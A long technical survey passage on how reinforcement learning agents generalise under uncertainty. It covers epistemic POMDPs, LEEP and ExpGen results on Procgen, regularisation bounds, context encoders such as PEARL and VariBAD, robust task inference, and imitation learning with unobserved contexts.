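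The zoo is fully observed in the usual sense because the map contains the answer, but the robot is uncertain how to read the map. A van with a working ice sensor that has trained only on dry roads is in the same position. On the first icy morning, it can detect the ice but does not know how ice affects braking. Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, warns against confusing this with a hidden context such as unmeasured friction. In both examples, the agent can see the context but does not know how the environment behaves in it.

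Ghosh and colleagues formalise this situation as the epistemic POMDP. A POMDP (partially observed Markov decision process) is an MDP in which the agent sees only part of the state. A prior P(M) over MDPs and training data D give a posterior P(M | D), and each episode of the epistemic POMDP then has three steps:

1. Draw an MDP M from P(M | D), and a starting state from M.
2. Show the agent the current state s, but never M.
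3. Generate all transitions and rewards by the rules of M until the episode ends.

The full state is the pair (M, s), but the agent observes only s. Each M covers every context, including those missing from training. In a maze game, for example, M is a complete hypothesis about how every maze behaves, rather than a single maze.

If J_M(π) is the expected return of policy π in M, its return in the epistemic POMDP is the posterior average:

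J(π) = E_{M ~ P(M | D)} [ J_M(π) ]

Ghosh and colleagues prove that if the true MDP is drawn from the prior the agent uses, a policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return at test time. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP therefore has the highest expected test return of all policies. The proof is short because the two returns are equal by definition under this assumption about the prior.

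The result depends heavily on that condition. With a posterior probability of 0.3 for ice, the van's brake test had a mean reward of 8.0. If 60% of such mornings were actually icy, the same policy would have a mean reward of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 − 0.5 = 6.5. The figure of 8.0 would still be correct for the epistemic POMDP, but it would no longer predict performance on the road. Even with a correct prior, the equality holds only on average over the environments that the prior could have produced, and does not guarantee the policy's performance in any single one.

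### The older Bayes-adaptive MDP

Researchers had already studied an equivalent problem, the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which is usually credited to Duff (2002). It replaces the hidden M with the agent's belief b, which is its current posterior over MDPs, and treats the pair (s, b) as the state. When action a leads to reward r and next state s′, the belief changes by Bayes' rule:

b′(M) ∝ b(M) P_M(s′, r | s, a)

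The agent can compute its own belief, so no part of this new state is hidden and the standard theory of MDPs applies. But the state space now includes every possible belief, which makes exact solutions intractable in all but the simplest problems. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to learning from a fixed dataset, and treats the epistemic POMDP and the Bayes-adaptive MDP as two names for the same problem.

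Ghosh and colleagues changed the setting more than the mathematics. Earlier work mostly concerned agents that keep learning in one environment, where early mistakes are worthwhile if they yield information. In the generalisation setting, training is over and the agent is judged on a single episode. Methods designed for long-run learning can do badly here. Thompson sampling, for instance, draws one hypothesis from the posterior and acts as if it were true, often for a whole episode before drawing again. This explores thoroughly over many episodes, but a bad draw can ruin performance in a single test episode.

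### Guessing until right

To isolate the problem, Ghosh and colleagues turned image classification into a game of repeated guesses. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and picks one of ten labels. A correct guess ends the episode with no penalty. After a wrong guess, the agent receives a penalty of 1 and guesses again at the same picture, for up to 20 steps.

On the training images, the best policy gives the correct label on its first guess, so an agent can reach it without learning what to do after a wrong guess. The DQN agent that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 10,000 images did not learn this. When it misclassified a new image, it gave the same wrong label at every step.

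Suppose the posterior for a new image gives three labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The Bayes-optimal policy tries the labels in order of probability, ruling out each wrong one, and makes 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 wrong guesses on average. After the first wrong guess, the probabilities of the other two labels rise to 0.75 and 0.25, so this is a simple example of a Bayes-adaptive policy.

A memoryless policy cannot eliminate anything, because the picture looks the same at every step. The best it can do is guess at random with well-chosen probabilities. If it names label y with probability π(y), it needs 1/π(y) guesses on average when y is correct. Its expected number of wrong guesses is therefore

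Σ p(y) (1/π(y) − 1) = Σ p(y)/π(y) − 1

This is smallest when p(y)/π(y)² is the same for every label, so π(y) must be proportional to √p(y). Here the guessing probabilities are 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and the average number of wrong guesses is 1.68.

| Strategy | Memory needed | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | All previous guesses | 0.5 |
| Best guess first, then uniform guessing | Whether this is the first guess | 1.2 |
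| Sampling in proportion to √p | None | 1.68 |
| Sampling in proportion to p | None | 2 |
| Uniform guessing | None | 2 |
| Repeating the best guess | None | 8 with a 20-step limit |

The last strategy is right immediately in 60% of episodes and never right in the other 40%. Sampling labels in proportion to their probabilities is no better than ignoring the probabilities, because it tries the unlikely labels too rarely. The long waits when one of them is correct cancel the gain from favouring the likely label.

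If the episode ended after one guess, the best policy would be to name the most probable label. Supervised learning can therefore generalise well without representing its uncertainty, but an agent that gets several attempts needs to know what to do after a failure. In the clothing experiment, the DQN agent did worse on test images than both an elimination agent and one that guessed uniformly at random after its first mistake, although all three performed equally well in training.

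*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to language models that solve mathematics problems. Its method, BARL, samples several candidate answers during training and treats each as a hypothesis about which answer earns the reward. It lowers the weight of hypotheses whose predicted rewards differ from the observed ones, which teaches the model when to abandon a line of reasoning. On models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, BARL outperformed standard reinforcement learning on several benchmarks and used up to 50% fewer tokens than GRPO, a common training algorithm.

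Zhang and colleagues also prove that the advantage of adapting can grow exponentially with the length of the problem. In their example with four equally likely answers, the adaptive policy earns 1 and a memoryless policy earns 1/4. That comparison assumes the memoryless policy settles on one answer. The gap would be smaller if it could backtrack and retry at random, as in the image game.

### Why an entropy bonus is not enough

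If the best memoryless policy is random, the right amount of randomness in each state depends on how uncertain the agent is there. Many algorithms, including PPO, already encourage randomness with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over several actions. But the bonus has the same weight in every state, so it does not adjust for the agent's uncertainty.

For an image with label probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, an agent following the square-root rule guesses the first label 83% of the time and makes 0.42 wrong guesses on average. An agent that kept the mixture from the earlier image would average 1.15. Ghosh and colleagues show that entropy-regularised learning recovers the best memoryless policy in some guessing problems, but it does so only if the posterior has the form that the entropy bonus implies.

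The mismatch can be much worse over long episodes. Ghosh and colleagues construct a branching maze whose goal is at either the far left or the far right, with equal probability. Any wrong end point sends the agent back to the start. The best memoryless policy picks the first turn at random and then keeps turning the same way, so it needs two attempts on average. If the agent instead takes the wrong turn 10% of the time at every later junction, it needs about 5 attempts in a maze with 10 turns and about 350 in one with 50. A fully deterministic policy never finds the goal in half of the cases, so the agent needs randomness, but only at the first junction.

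An agent also cannot always produce good behaviour by combining the best policies for the separate hypotheses. The van's brake test had the highest mean reward when the road surface was unknown, but it would be a waste on a road known to be dry or known to be icy. Ghosh and colleagues prove a similar result for memoryless policies, where the best action under uncertainty may be one that no optimal policy for any single hypothesis would take.

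### LEEP: penalising what other policies would not do

Since the exact posterior is out of reach, Ghosh and colleagues propose an approximation called LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP), which needs only the training levels and a standard algorithm such as PPO. It works as follows:

1. Resample the training levels with replacement, once for each of n policies. Each resample stands in for one draw from the posterior.
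2. Start n policies with separate networks.
3. Let each policy πᵢ play only the levels in its own resample.
4. Update πᵢ to reduce its usual PPO loss plus a penalty, α E_s[ KL(πᵢ(· | s) ‖ π̄(· | s)) ], where π̄ is the combined policy and α sets the strength of the penalty.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then use the combined policy at test time.

The combined policy takes the highest probability that any member gives each action and rescales the results to sum to one:

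π̄(a | s) = maxᵢ πᵢ(a | s) / Σ_{a′} maxᵢ πᵢ(a′ | s)

Suppose four policies reach a junction in a maze. If all of them turn left with probability 0.9, so does the combined policy, and the penalty is zero. If one of them instead turns right with probability 0.9, the maximum is 0.9 for both directions, and the combined policy turns each way half the time. Each member then has a KL divergence of 0.37 from the combined policy. Averaging the four policies would give left a probability of 0.7. Taking the maximum is deliberately optimistic, since the combined policy can still readily choose an action that only one member favours.

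The penalty works as a regulariser because each policy has missed some of the levels that the others trained on. For any level one policy trains on, each other policy has a 37% chance of never having seen it. When it hasn't, its behaviour there shows how a reasonable agent would handle an unfamiliar level. If the first policy has merely memorised the route, the others will probably disagree with it and the penalty will be high. If it uses a strategy that works everywhere, such as peeking through the windows, the others can learn it too and the penalty disappears. Unlike an entropy bonus, the penalty doesn't discourage confident behaviour when the policies trained on other resamples agree with it.

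Ghosh and colleagues justify the design with a lower bound. The return of the combined policy, averaged over the n resampled environments, is at least

(1/n) Σᵢ J_{Mᵢ}(πᵢ) − [√2 r_max / ((1 − γ)² n)] Σᵢ E_s[ √KL(πᵢ(· | s) ‖ π̄(· | s)) ]

Here r_max is the largest reward in absolute value, and γ is the discount factor, which weights a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. The bound is high when the members do well on their own levels and resemble the combined policy. It motivates the form of the objective, but it is informative only if the policies are nearly identical. At γ = 0.99, the second term is about 14,000 r_max times the average square root of the KL divergence, whereas no return can exceed 100 r_max. LEEP also uses the KL divergence itself instead of its square root, and Rahme notes that LEEP's gradient step does not exactly optimise the stated objective.

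LEEP's policies are memoryless, so they can turn at random at an unfamiliar junction but can't remember that left was a dead end. LEEP therefore searches for a policy like the square-root rule rather than elimination. Its policies also couldn't use the result of a brake test in later decisions.

### The original results on Procgen

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games with a large gap between training and test returns. They used 200 training levels, four policies, a penalty strength of 1 and five random seeds. LEEP and the PPO baseline used the same total number of environment steps, so each LEEP policy learned from a quarter as much experience as PPO. They report that LEEP achieved higher test returns than PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and equal returns in BigFish with less variation between seeds.

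Rahme gives the test returns after 25 million steps, by which point a clear lead had appeared only in Maze and Heist:

| Method | Maze | Heist | BigFish | Dodgeball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.11 | 2.84 | 3.89 | 1.68 |
| PPO with a recurrent context encoder | 5.25 | 2.83 | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| LEEP | 6.53 | 3.73 | 4.16 | 1.69 |

The second row is a test of whether memory alone would solve the problem. Its encoder reads the episode so far and learned to identify the training level with over 99% accuracy, but the policy that used this information generalised no better than PPO. Because nothing was hidden during training, the policy did not learn to resolve uncertainty. Memory helps an agent generalise only if it trains on problems in which it is uncertain.

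The difference was larger with only 50 training levels in Maze. PPO's test return fell during training and ended below that of the untrained random policy, while LEEP avoided this decline.

Further comparisons help identify the source of the gain. An ensemble without the penalty beat PPO but not LEEP. Averaging the policies worked less well than taking their maximum. Distral, an earlier method with a similar penalty but a separate policy for each training task, learned the training levels faster without generalising better. In Rahme's Maze tests, with the same number of gradient steps per policy, the return rose from 5.11 with one policy to 5.85 with two, 6.53 with four and 6.91 with eight. Penalty strengths of 1 and 10 gave almost the same return there, while 0.01 and 100 gave no improvement over no penalty. These results fit the theory, but Maze was the game on which Ghosh and colleagues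 had chosen the penalty strength.

### Later tests

In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) ran LEEP ten times on each of the 16 Procgen games, using the original code and settings. LEEP's average test return was higher than PPO's in Maze, Heist and BigFish and lower in the other 13 games, sometimes by a large margin.

The table shows six of those games and includes results for ExpGen, the method Zisselman and colleagues propose. The last column gives the return of uniformly random play. Keshari (2026) measured this return with separate evaluation code in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, so comparisons with that column are approximate.

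| Game | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | Not measured |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 3.2 | 31.0 | 1.7 |
| BossFight | 7.4 | 0.5 | 7.7 | 0.1 |

LEEP did badly in the last three games mostly because it failed to learn the training levels. On those levels it scored 1.9 in Miner, where PPO scored 11.3, and 5.3 in StarPilot, where PPO scored 29.0. Dividing the experience among four policies may have left each with too little. The penalty may also have kept the policies too random, since taking the maximum tends to flatten the combined policy whenever its members differ. Zisselman and colleagues saw a similar pattern after doubling the training time, which makes a shortage of experience alone a less likely explanation. Whatever the cause, the original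 four games made LEEP look better as a general-purpose algorithm than it is.

ExpGen keeps the epistemic POMDP but changes how the agent acts when it is uncertain. It trains ten policies to earn reward and one policy, with memory, to visit as many different states as possible. At test time the agent follows the reward-seeking policies when enough of them agree on an action. Otherwise it follows the exploring policy for a random number of steps, then checks for agreement again. The exploring policy transfers well to new levels. After training on 200 mazes, its score was 1.7% lower on new ones, compared with 38.8% lower for a reward-seeking policy. ExpGen solved 83% of the test mazes. In mazes, where an agent has to search widely, purposeful exploration is evidently much better than LEEP's random actions.

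Exploring at test time also has drawbacks. Zisselman and colleagues point out that it needs restrictions wherever one wrong action could be disastrous. ExpGen's average return was also lower than PPO's in a few games, such as Plunder (5.5 against 7.8).

Extra exploration during training has had much less effect. *Explore-Go* (2024) adds up to 200 exploratory steps at the start of each training episode, so that the agent learns from more varied starting points. It made no significant difference to test performance in 11 of the 16 games.

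Keshari compared sampling actions from a trained PPO policy's probabilities with always taking the most probable action, using the same networks on unseen levels. In Miner, the sampled policy scored 5.93 and the deterministic one 0.60, which is below the 1.17 of random play. The deterministic policy may have repeated its mistakes, as in the image game, but Keshari did not isolate the cause. In FruitBot, the deterministic policy did better, scoring 25.79 against 22.89 for sampling. Neither rule is therefore best everywhere, as the theory implies for randomness that does not depend on the agent's uncertainty.

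In Heist, Keshari's PPO agents scored 2.88 on unseen levels after 8 million training steps, statistically indistinguishable from random play at 3.15. Training for 25 million steps raised their return on the training levels to 6.94 but did not improve it on the unseen ones. Rahme reports a similar score for PPO, 2.84, and LEEP's 3.73 is only slightly higher. LEEP's gain over PPO may therefore be mostly a recovery from performance no better than chance, whereas ExpGen's 7.4 is well above chance.

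### What regularisation can guarantee

LEEP's penalty seemed to help in some games, but the method's lower bound covers the resampled environments, not new ones. Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman (2021), in *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability*, ask how many training environments an agent needs before its performance carries over to a new one. They assume that the N training environments and the test environment are drawn independently from one prior, and that the agent can practise in the training environments without limit. They measure success by regret, which is how much worse the agent performs in total over T steps than the Bayes-optimal policy for that prior.

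Simply minimising the average training cost can require an enormous number of training environments, N. In one counterexample, each environment has a secret binary code of length T, there are 2ᵀ codes, and the correct final action depends on the code. An episode usually reveals the code, but this doesn't help an agent that never encountered that code in training. Even after 2ᵀ random draws, about 37% of the codes are missing from the training set. For T = 20, a policy trained on over a million environments still fails on a substantial share of new ones.

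Tamar and colleagues therefore add a regularisation term to the training cost:

(1/N) Σᵢ E[ Σₜ Cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) + λ ‖π(· | hₜ)‖₂ ]

where Cᵢ is the cost in environment i, hₜ is the history so far, λ sets the strength of the regularisation and ‖·‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the vector of action probabilities. That length is 1 for a deterministic choice and smallest for a uniform one, so the term favours randomness.

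The proof uses algorithmic stability. A training method is stable if leaving out one of its N training environments barely changes the result. A stable method cannot have memorised any single environment, so its average training cost is close to its expected cost on a new one. Regularisation is known to give stability for convex objectives, but a policy's cost in an MDP is not convex. Tamar and colleagues show that the regularised cost still rises at least quadratically as the policy moves away from the optimum, which is enough for stability. Under their assumptions, leaving out one environment changes the regularised cost by at most a constant divided by λN.

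Stronger regularisation makes the policy more stable but also pulls it away from the best one. Tamar and colleagues show that, if the prior contains finitely many environments, setting λ = N^(−1/3) balances the two effects, and the bound on regret shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/3). The number of environments needed then no longer grows exponentially with T.

However, the constants are very large. With ten equally likely environments, two actions, ten steps and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the bound at 90% confidence falls below the largest possible regret only when N exceeds about 11 million. On average, about 30 random draws are enough to sample every environment at least once. The theorem therefore establishes how the number of training environments needed scales, but it is not a guide to how many to collect.

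The regulariser in this theorem is also the generic kind that failed in the branching maze, because it favours randomness in every state regardless of uncertainty. The two results are compatible because the maze shows that a fixed amount of randomness can be ruinous under a given posterior, whereas Tamar and colleagues shrink λ as the number of training environments grows and include the remaining distortion in the regret. Their theorem does not cover LEEP, whose penalty depends on the disagreement among policies.

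If the prior contains infinitely many environments, the guarantee also assumes that any history possible in one environment is possible in every other, with a probability that is not too much smaller. The bound depends on the permitted ratio between these probabilities, which can itself grow exponentially with T. Tamar and colleagues explain that this regulariser needs some assumption of this kind because training does not determine how a policy will act in states that no training environment could reach.

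## Inferring hidden conditions during an episode

To adapt during an episode, an agent needs to keep updating its belief about the hidden context. Exact updates are rarely feasible, so researchers train a neural network to approximate them. This network, called a context encoder, compresses recent states, actions and rewards into a short vector z, or into a probability distribution over such vectors. The policy or a model of the environment then takes z as an extra input. On the hill road, z might come to represent grip, even though nobody labels any training trip as slippery.

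The encoder learns from many environments with different contexts, and the agent starts each episode without being told which one it is in. Training an agent this way to adapt quickly to new tasks is called meta-reinforcement learning. The collection of training environments serves as the prior.

### Training an encoder to form a belief

Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, introduced an influential version called PEARL. Its encoder q(z | h) reads the experience h collected so far in a task and outputs a Gaussian distribution over z. Written as a loss to minimise over tasks M, the training objective is

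E_M [ E_{z ~ q(z | h)} [ L(M, z) ] + β KL(q(z | h) ‖ N(0, I)) ]

In the version that worked best, L is the error of a network that predicts returns. N(0, I) is the prior, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension, and β sets the strength of the KL term, which penalizes information in the belief. In one dimension, for example, moving the belief from the prior to a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 adds 0.82β to the loss, so the move lowers the total loss only if it reduces L by more than that. Rakelly and colleagues include the term to stop z from recording accidental details of the training tasks.

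PEARL's encoder converts each transition into a Gaussian over the hidden variable z, then multiplies the Gaussians together to form a belief about z. The order of the transitions doesn't matter, and the belief narrows as they accumulate. For example, four Gaussians, each with a standard deviation of 1, produce a belief with a standard deviation of 0.5. The belief narrows even when the evidence conflicts. If one transition's Gaussian is centred on z = −2 and another's on z = 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, their product is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.71. A well-trained encoder can avoid this by giving ambiguous transitions wide Gaussians, but it has no training signal for conditions it never encountered.

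Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, trained the encoder to predict the environment instead. At step t, the encoder reads the history hₜ, and a second network, the decoder, uses z to predict the states and rewards of the entire episode τ, including those still to come. The objective at that step is

ELBOₜ = E_{z ~ q(z | hₜ)} [ ln p(τ | z) ] − KL(q(z | hₜ) ‖ q(z | hₜ₋₁))

ELBO stands for evidence lower bound, because the expression is never larger than the log probability of the episode under the model. Here the KL term keeps the belief near the belief one step earlier, starting from N(0, I). This imitates Bayes' rule, in which each posterior serves as the prior for the next observation. The full objective adds the policy's return J:

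E_M [ J(π) + λ Σₜ ELBOₜ ]

where λ weights prediction against reward. In practice, Zintgraf and colleagues updated the encoder only on the prediction part, which was faster and avoided interference between the two goals. At test time they discarded the decoder and left all weights fixed, so the agent adapts only through its changing belief.

### One sample or the whole belief

PEARL applies Thompson sampling, drawing one z per episode from its learned posterior. VariBAD instead gives its policy the parameters of the whole posterior, such as the mean and standard deviation, and updates them at every step, which makes the policy approximately Bayes-adaptive.

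On the frosty road, where the probability of ice is 0.3, an agent that samples one hypothesis drives fast on 70% of mornings and slowly on the rest, regardless of the actual surface. Its mean reward is 0.7 × 5.8 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.56, which is worse than the 5.8 from always driving fast. It never tests the brakes, because neither hypothesis alone justifies the test. A policy that acts on the whole belief can use the test and earn a mean reward of 8.0.

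Zintgraf and colleagues measured the same effect in a small gridworld with a hidden goal and episodes of 15 steps. A Bayes-optimal agent searched the possible cells systematically, and from its second episode onwards it performed as well as an agent that knew where the goal was. VariBAD reached that level from its third episode. Posterior sampling needed six episodes because it walked to one guessed cell at a time and often crossed cells it had already ruled out.

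Sampling is still far better than ignoring uncertainty. Rakelly and colleagues tested PEARL on a navigation task that gave a reward only near the hidden goal, and it began to adapt after about five trajectories. A variant whose encoder produced a single point instead of a distribution could not solve the task. PEARL also needed 20 to 100 times less training experience than earlier methods on six simulated locomotion problems, partly because its policy could learn from old data. Performance fell significantly when Rakelly and colleagues also gave the encoder experience from the entire stored history, because that experience differed from what the current policy would collect in a new task.

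### Inside and outside the training range

PEARL and variBAD were built for test tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. It is harder to say how such methods behave when gravity or friction falls outside the training range.

Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, studied this with DALI, which adds a context encoder to the world model of Dreamer. The encoder reads a window of recent observations o and actions a, and learns by predicting the next observation:

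L = E ‖oₜ₊₁ − f(oₜ, aₜ, zₜ)‖²

An optional second loss makes DALI's inferred context, zₜ, and Dreamer's internal state linearly predictable from each other. Because zₜ is a single vector, it gives no explicit measure of uncertainty about the context.

One test task was to swing a ball on a string into a cup. In training, gravity ranged from 4.9 to 14.7 m/s² and string length from 0.15 to 0.45. The extrapolation tests extended these ranges to 0.98–19.6 m/s² and 0.03–0.6. The other task used a walking robot, with the same gravity ranges and with motor strength from 0.5 to 1.5 in training and 0.1 to 2.0 in the extrapolation tests. The table gives normalised scores, averaged over the middle half of the results, for the better DALI variant on each task.

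| Agent and test range | Ball in cup, sensor readings | Ball in cup, camera images | Walker, sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALI, inside the training range | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DALI, outside it | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| Dreamer without the encoder, outside it | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| Best agent told the true context, outside it | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.75 |

Röder and colleagues report an improvement over plain Dreamer of up to 96.4% in extrapolation. That figure is the rise from 0.14 to 0.27, which still leaves DALI far below its score inside the range. With sensor readings, DALI lost 61% of its score on the ball task and 20% on the walker. When only one of the two ball parameters was outside its range, the score was 0.68. (Some of the loss may come from the tasks themselves, since catching a ball on a string a tenth of the usual length could be hard for any agent.)

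The agents in the last row of the table received the true gravity and string length, so they had nothing to infer, yet they still failed outside the range. DALI led except on the walker with camera images, where an agent told the context scored 0.78 and DALI scored 0.76, but neither came close to the scores inside the range. Inference was therefore not the main obstacle. Like the van with a working ice sensor and no experience of ice, these agents could identify the condition but had not learned how to act in it.

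Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound that separates these problems. A policy's value in the real task differs from its value in the learned model by at most

ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ R_max ε_P / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute value, ε_R is the error in predicted rewards and ε_P the error in predicted transitions. Each of these errors is a sum of three parts: information lost in compressing the state, inaccuracy of the model even when it knows the task, and error in inferring the task. A better encoder reduces the last part. Outside the training range, the inaccuracy of the model can dominate.

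*Vintix* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2025) uses a transformer with 300 million parameters and no separate encoder. The model predicts the next action from up to 8,192 past steps, often spanning many episodes. Its training histories come from 87 tasks. Each history begins with random actions and gradually shifts to those of a competent demonstrator, so the model learns to continue a pattern of improvement.

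Polubarov and colleagues tested Vintix on simulated robots with physics absent from its training data, raising viscosity from 0 to 0.05 or 0.1 and changing gravity by 10% in either direction. Vintix still approached the demonstrators' performance, but needed more episodes to do so. On an industrial control problem, it was trained on settings from 0 to 75 and tested on settings from 80 to 100, where its final performance was slightly lower. These results look much better than DALI's, but the shifts were also much milder. Gravity changed by only 10%, whereas DALI was tested at a tenth or twice Earth's gravity. A policy that did not adapt at all might have handled some of the 10% change.

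Vintix generally performed poorly on entirely new tasks. It reached 47% of the demonstrator's score when unlocking a door and 31% when opening a different door with two robot hands. It matched random actions when picking objects from a bin and did worse than random when handling a kettle.

*Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) describes a navigation experiment in which test goals could lie anywhere on a circle. The experiment compared agents trained on goals from the whole circle with agents trained on goals from only part of it or on a biased sample. Training on the whole circle consistently worked best, and an agent whose training goals did not cover the test goals overfitted and failed to generalise.

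### Recognising an environment or learning it

One explanation is that an encoder may only be choosing among environments it already knows. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, call this environment recognition. With training environments e and a long history C, the model's prediction of the next observation o′ from the current situation x is

p(o′ | x, C) = Σₑ p(e | C) pₑ(o′ | x)

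This is a Bayesian model average over a finite set. If the van has trained only on dry tarmac and ice, it can treat gravel as either one or a mixture of both, but more driving on gravel will not give it a correct model. Wang and colleagues' upper bound on the prediction error therefore includes the mismatch between the new environment and the most similar training environment, which does not shrink with experience.

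The alternative is environment learning, in which the model estimates the new transitions directly from the history. Its bound has no such residual and shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, but it grows with the complexity of the environment. For a fully observed world with 100 states and four actions, the guarantee at 95% confidence begins only after about 6.6 million steps, so the bound explains the trend but gives little information about a single trip.

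Wang and colleagues tested which of the two emerges by training a world model on camera images from either 128 or 32,000 mazes, with 320 million frames in both cases. They scored its prediction of the next image in decibels, where a gain of 3 halves the squared error. After 10,000 steps in a maze, the results were as follows.

| Training mazes | Familiar mazes | New mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 26.0 | 21.5 |
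| 32,000 | 25.1 | 24.7 |

The model trained on few mazes predicted familiar ones slightly better, but its squared error was roughly 2.8 times as large on new ones. Training on many mazes nearly removed the gap. The new mazes came from the same generator as the training mazes, so the result concerns interpolation.

A second experiment varied the physics of a pole balanced on a cart. Performance depended on the range of training environments as well as their number. Models trained on 8,000 environments from a narrow range performed about as well as models trained on 16 from a wide range, and both performed far worse than a model trained on 8,000 from the wide range. Collecting more environments within the same range is therefore a poor substitute for widening it.

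### Choosing a cautious task vector

When all the data come from a single environment, an encoder cannot learn how conditions vary. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026) addresses this case for behaviour foundation models. Such a model trains on exploratory data without rewards and produces one policy for each value of a vector z, which here identifies a task instead of a hidden condition. To imitate an expert, the usual method takes about a minute to pick the z whose policy best reproduces a few demonstrations.

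*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that this way of inferring a task can transfer further than ordinary meta-learning. In its wind experiment, agents trained on goals in three quadrants of a plane, then had to reach goals in the fourth. Supervised meta-learning overfitted when the training goals were limited, whereas behaviour foundation models, which infer a task vector, continued to adapt over long horizons. Meta-learning did better when the data were diverse, because it benefited from the diversity and the behaviour foundation models did not.

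Neither approach prepares a policy for altered dynamics if the pretraining data contain only one set of dynamics. Agrawal and colleagues therefore change how z is chosen and leave the pretrained model alone:

min_z max_{P ∈ 𝒫} E_{s ~ ρ_P} [ L_z(s) ]

L_z(s) is the imitation error in state s, and ρ_P is how often the expert would visit each state under transition probabilities P. The set 𝒫 contains every P within a chosen distance of the original transition probabilities at each state and action. The designer looks for the z with the smallest error under the worst P in 𝒫.

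The lighter of their two algorithms replaces the search over transition probabilities with a search over state frequencies. For a permitted shift ε, it solves

min_z min_λ { E[(L_z(s) − λ)₊] + ε (max L_z − λ)₊ + λ }

where (x)₊ is x if positive and 0 otherwise, and both the average and the maximum run over demonstrated states. The effect is simpler than the formula: the smallest losses, making up a share ε of the total frequency, are replaced by the largest loss. If five equally common states have losses of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 4, their average is 1.2. At ε = 0.2, one zero becomes a 4 and the average rises to 2. The chosen z must therefore do reasonably well in the states that are hardest to imitate, but a skid that appears in no demonstration has no influence on it.

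This version can be too cautious, because it allows state frequencies that no real change in dynamics could produce. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 1% change in the transition probabilities already permits ε = 0.99. The heavier algorithm rules out these frequencies by requiring that visits to each state match the flow into it from earlier states.

Agrawal and colleagues tested both algorithms on 12 tasks with simulated walking and running robots, using four demonstrations per task. They altered gravity, body mass, joint friction, motor strength and other properties. Both outperformed the usual choice of z by a wider margin as the changes grew, and the slower algorithm did best in most settings. It took ten minutes per task and the faster one took five, compared with more than five hours for two earlier robust methods that train a separate policy for each task.

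The experts in these tests were behaviour foundation models, which may have favoured methods that imitate with the same kind of model. The advantage also disappeared when the pretraining data contained 100,000 transitions instead of a million. The method keeps no posterior, and z stays fixed once the robot starts moving. With this method, the van would drive moderately everywhere, whereas a context encoder could infer during the drive whether moderation is necessary.

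### Latching: when an imitator learns from its own mistakes in the wrong way

Imitators can also infer hidden conditions from experience, but they face a problem that reward-driven agents do not. The expert giving the demonstrations often knows the context, so the expert's past actions are clues to it. If an expert driver brakes early at the first bend, for example, the road is probably icy. An imitator with memory learns to use such clues, but when it drives by itself, the past actions in its memory are its own, and it chose them without knowing whether the road was icy.

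In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) analyse the error with a five-armed game in which one arm is correct for the whole episode. Suppose the expert, who knows the correct arm, pulls it 90% of the time and each other arm 2.5% of the time. Each pull gives positive or negative feedback, which is flipped 30% of the time. The imitator starts without knowing which arm is correct, pulls one at random and gets negative feedback.

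A learner trained only on the expert's histories uses what Swamy and colleagues call the off-policy posterior over the context c:

p_off(c | h) ∝ p(c) ∏ᵢ π_E(aᵢ | c, sᵢ) P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c)

The factor π_E is the probability that the expert would take action aᵢ in state sᵢ and context c. It belongs there if the expert acted. If the learner acted without knowing c, the action itself carries no information about c, and only its consequences do. The correct formula, the on-policy posterior, leaves that factor out:

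p_on(c | h) ∝ p(c) ∏ᵢ P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c)

In the game, the next state simply records the feedback. The two calculations are:

| Hypothesis | Treating the pull as the expert's | Treating the pull as the learner's own |
|---|---|---|
| The pulled arm is correct | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.054 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| One of the other four is correct | 0.8 × 0.025 × 0.7 = 0.014 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| Resulting belief in the pulled arm | 0.054 / 0.068 = 0.79 | 0.06 / 0.62 = 0.10 |

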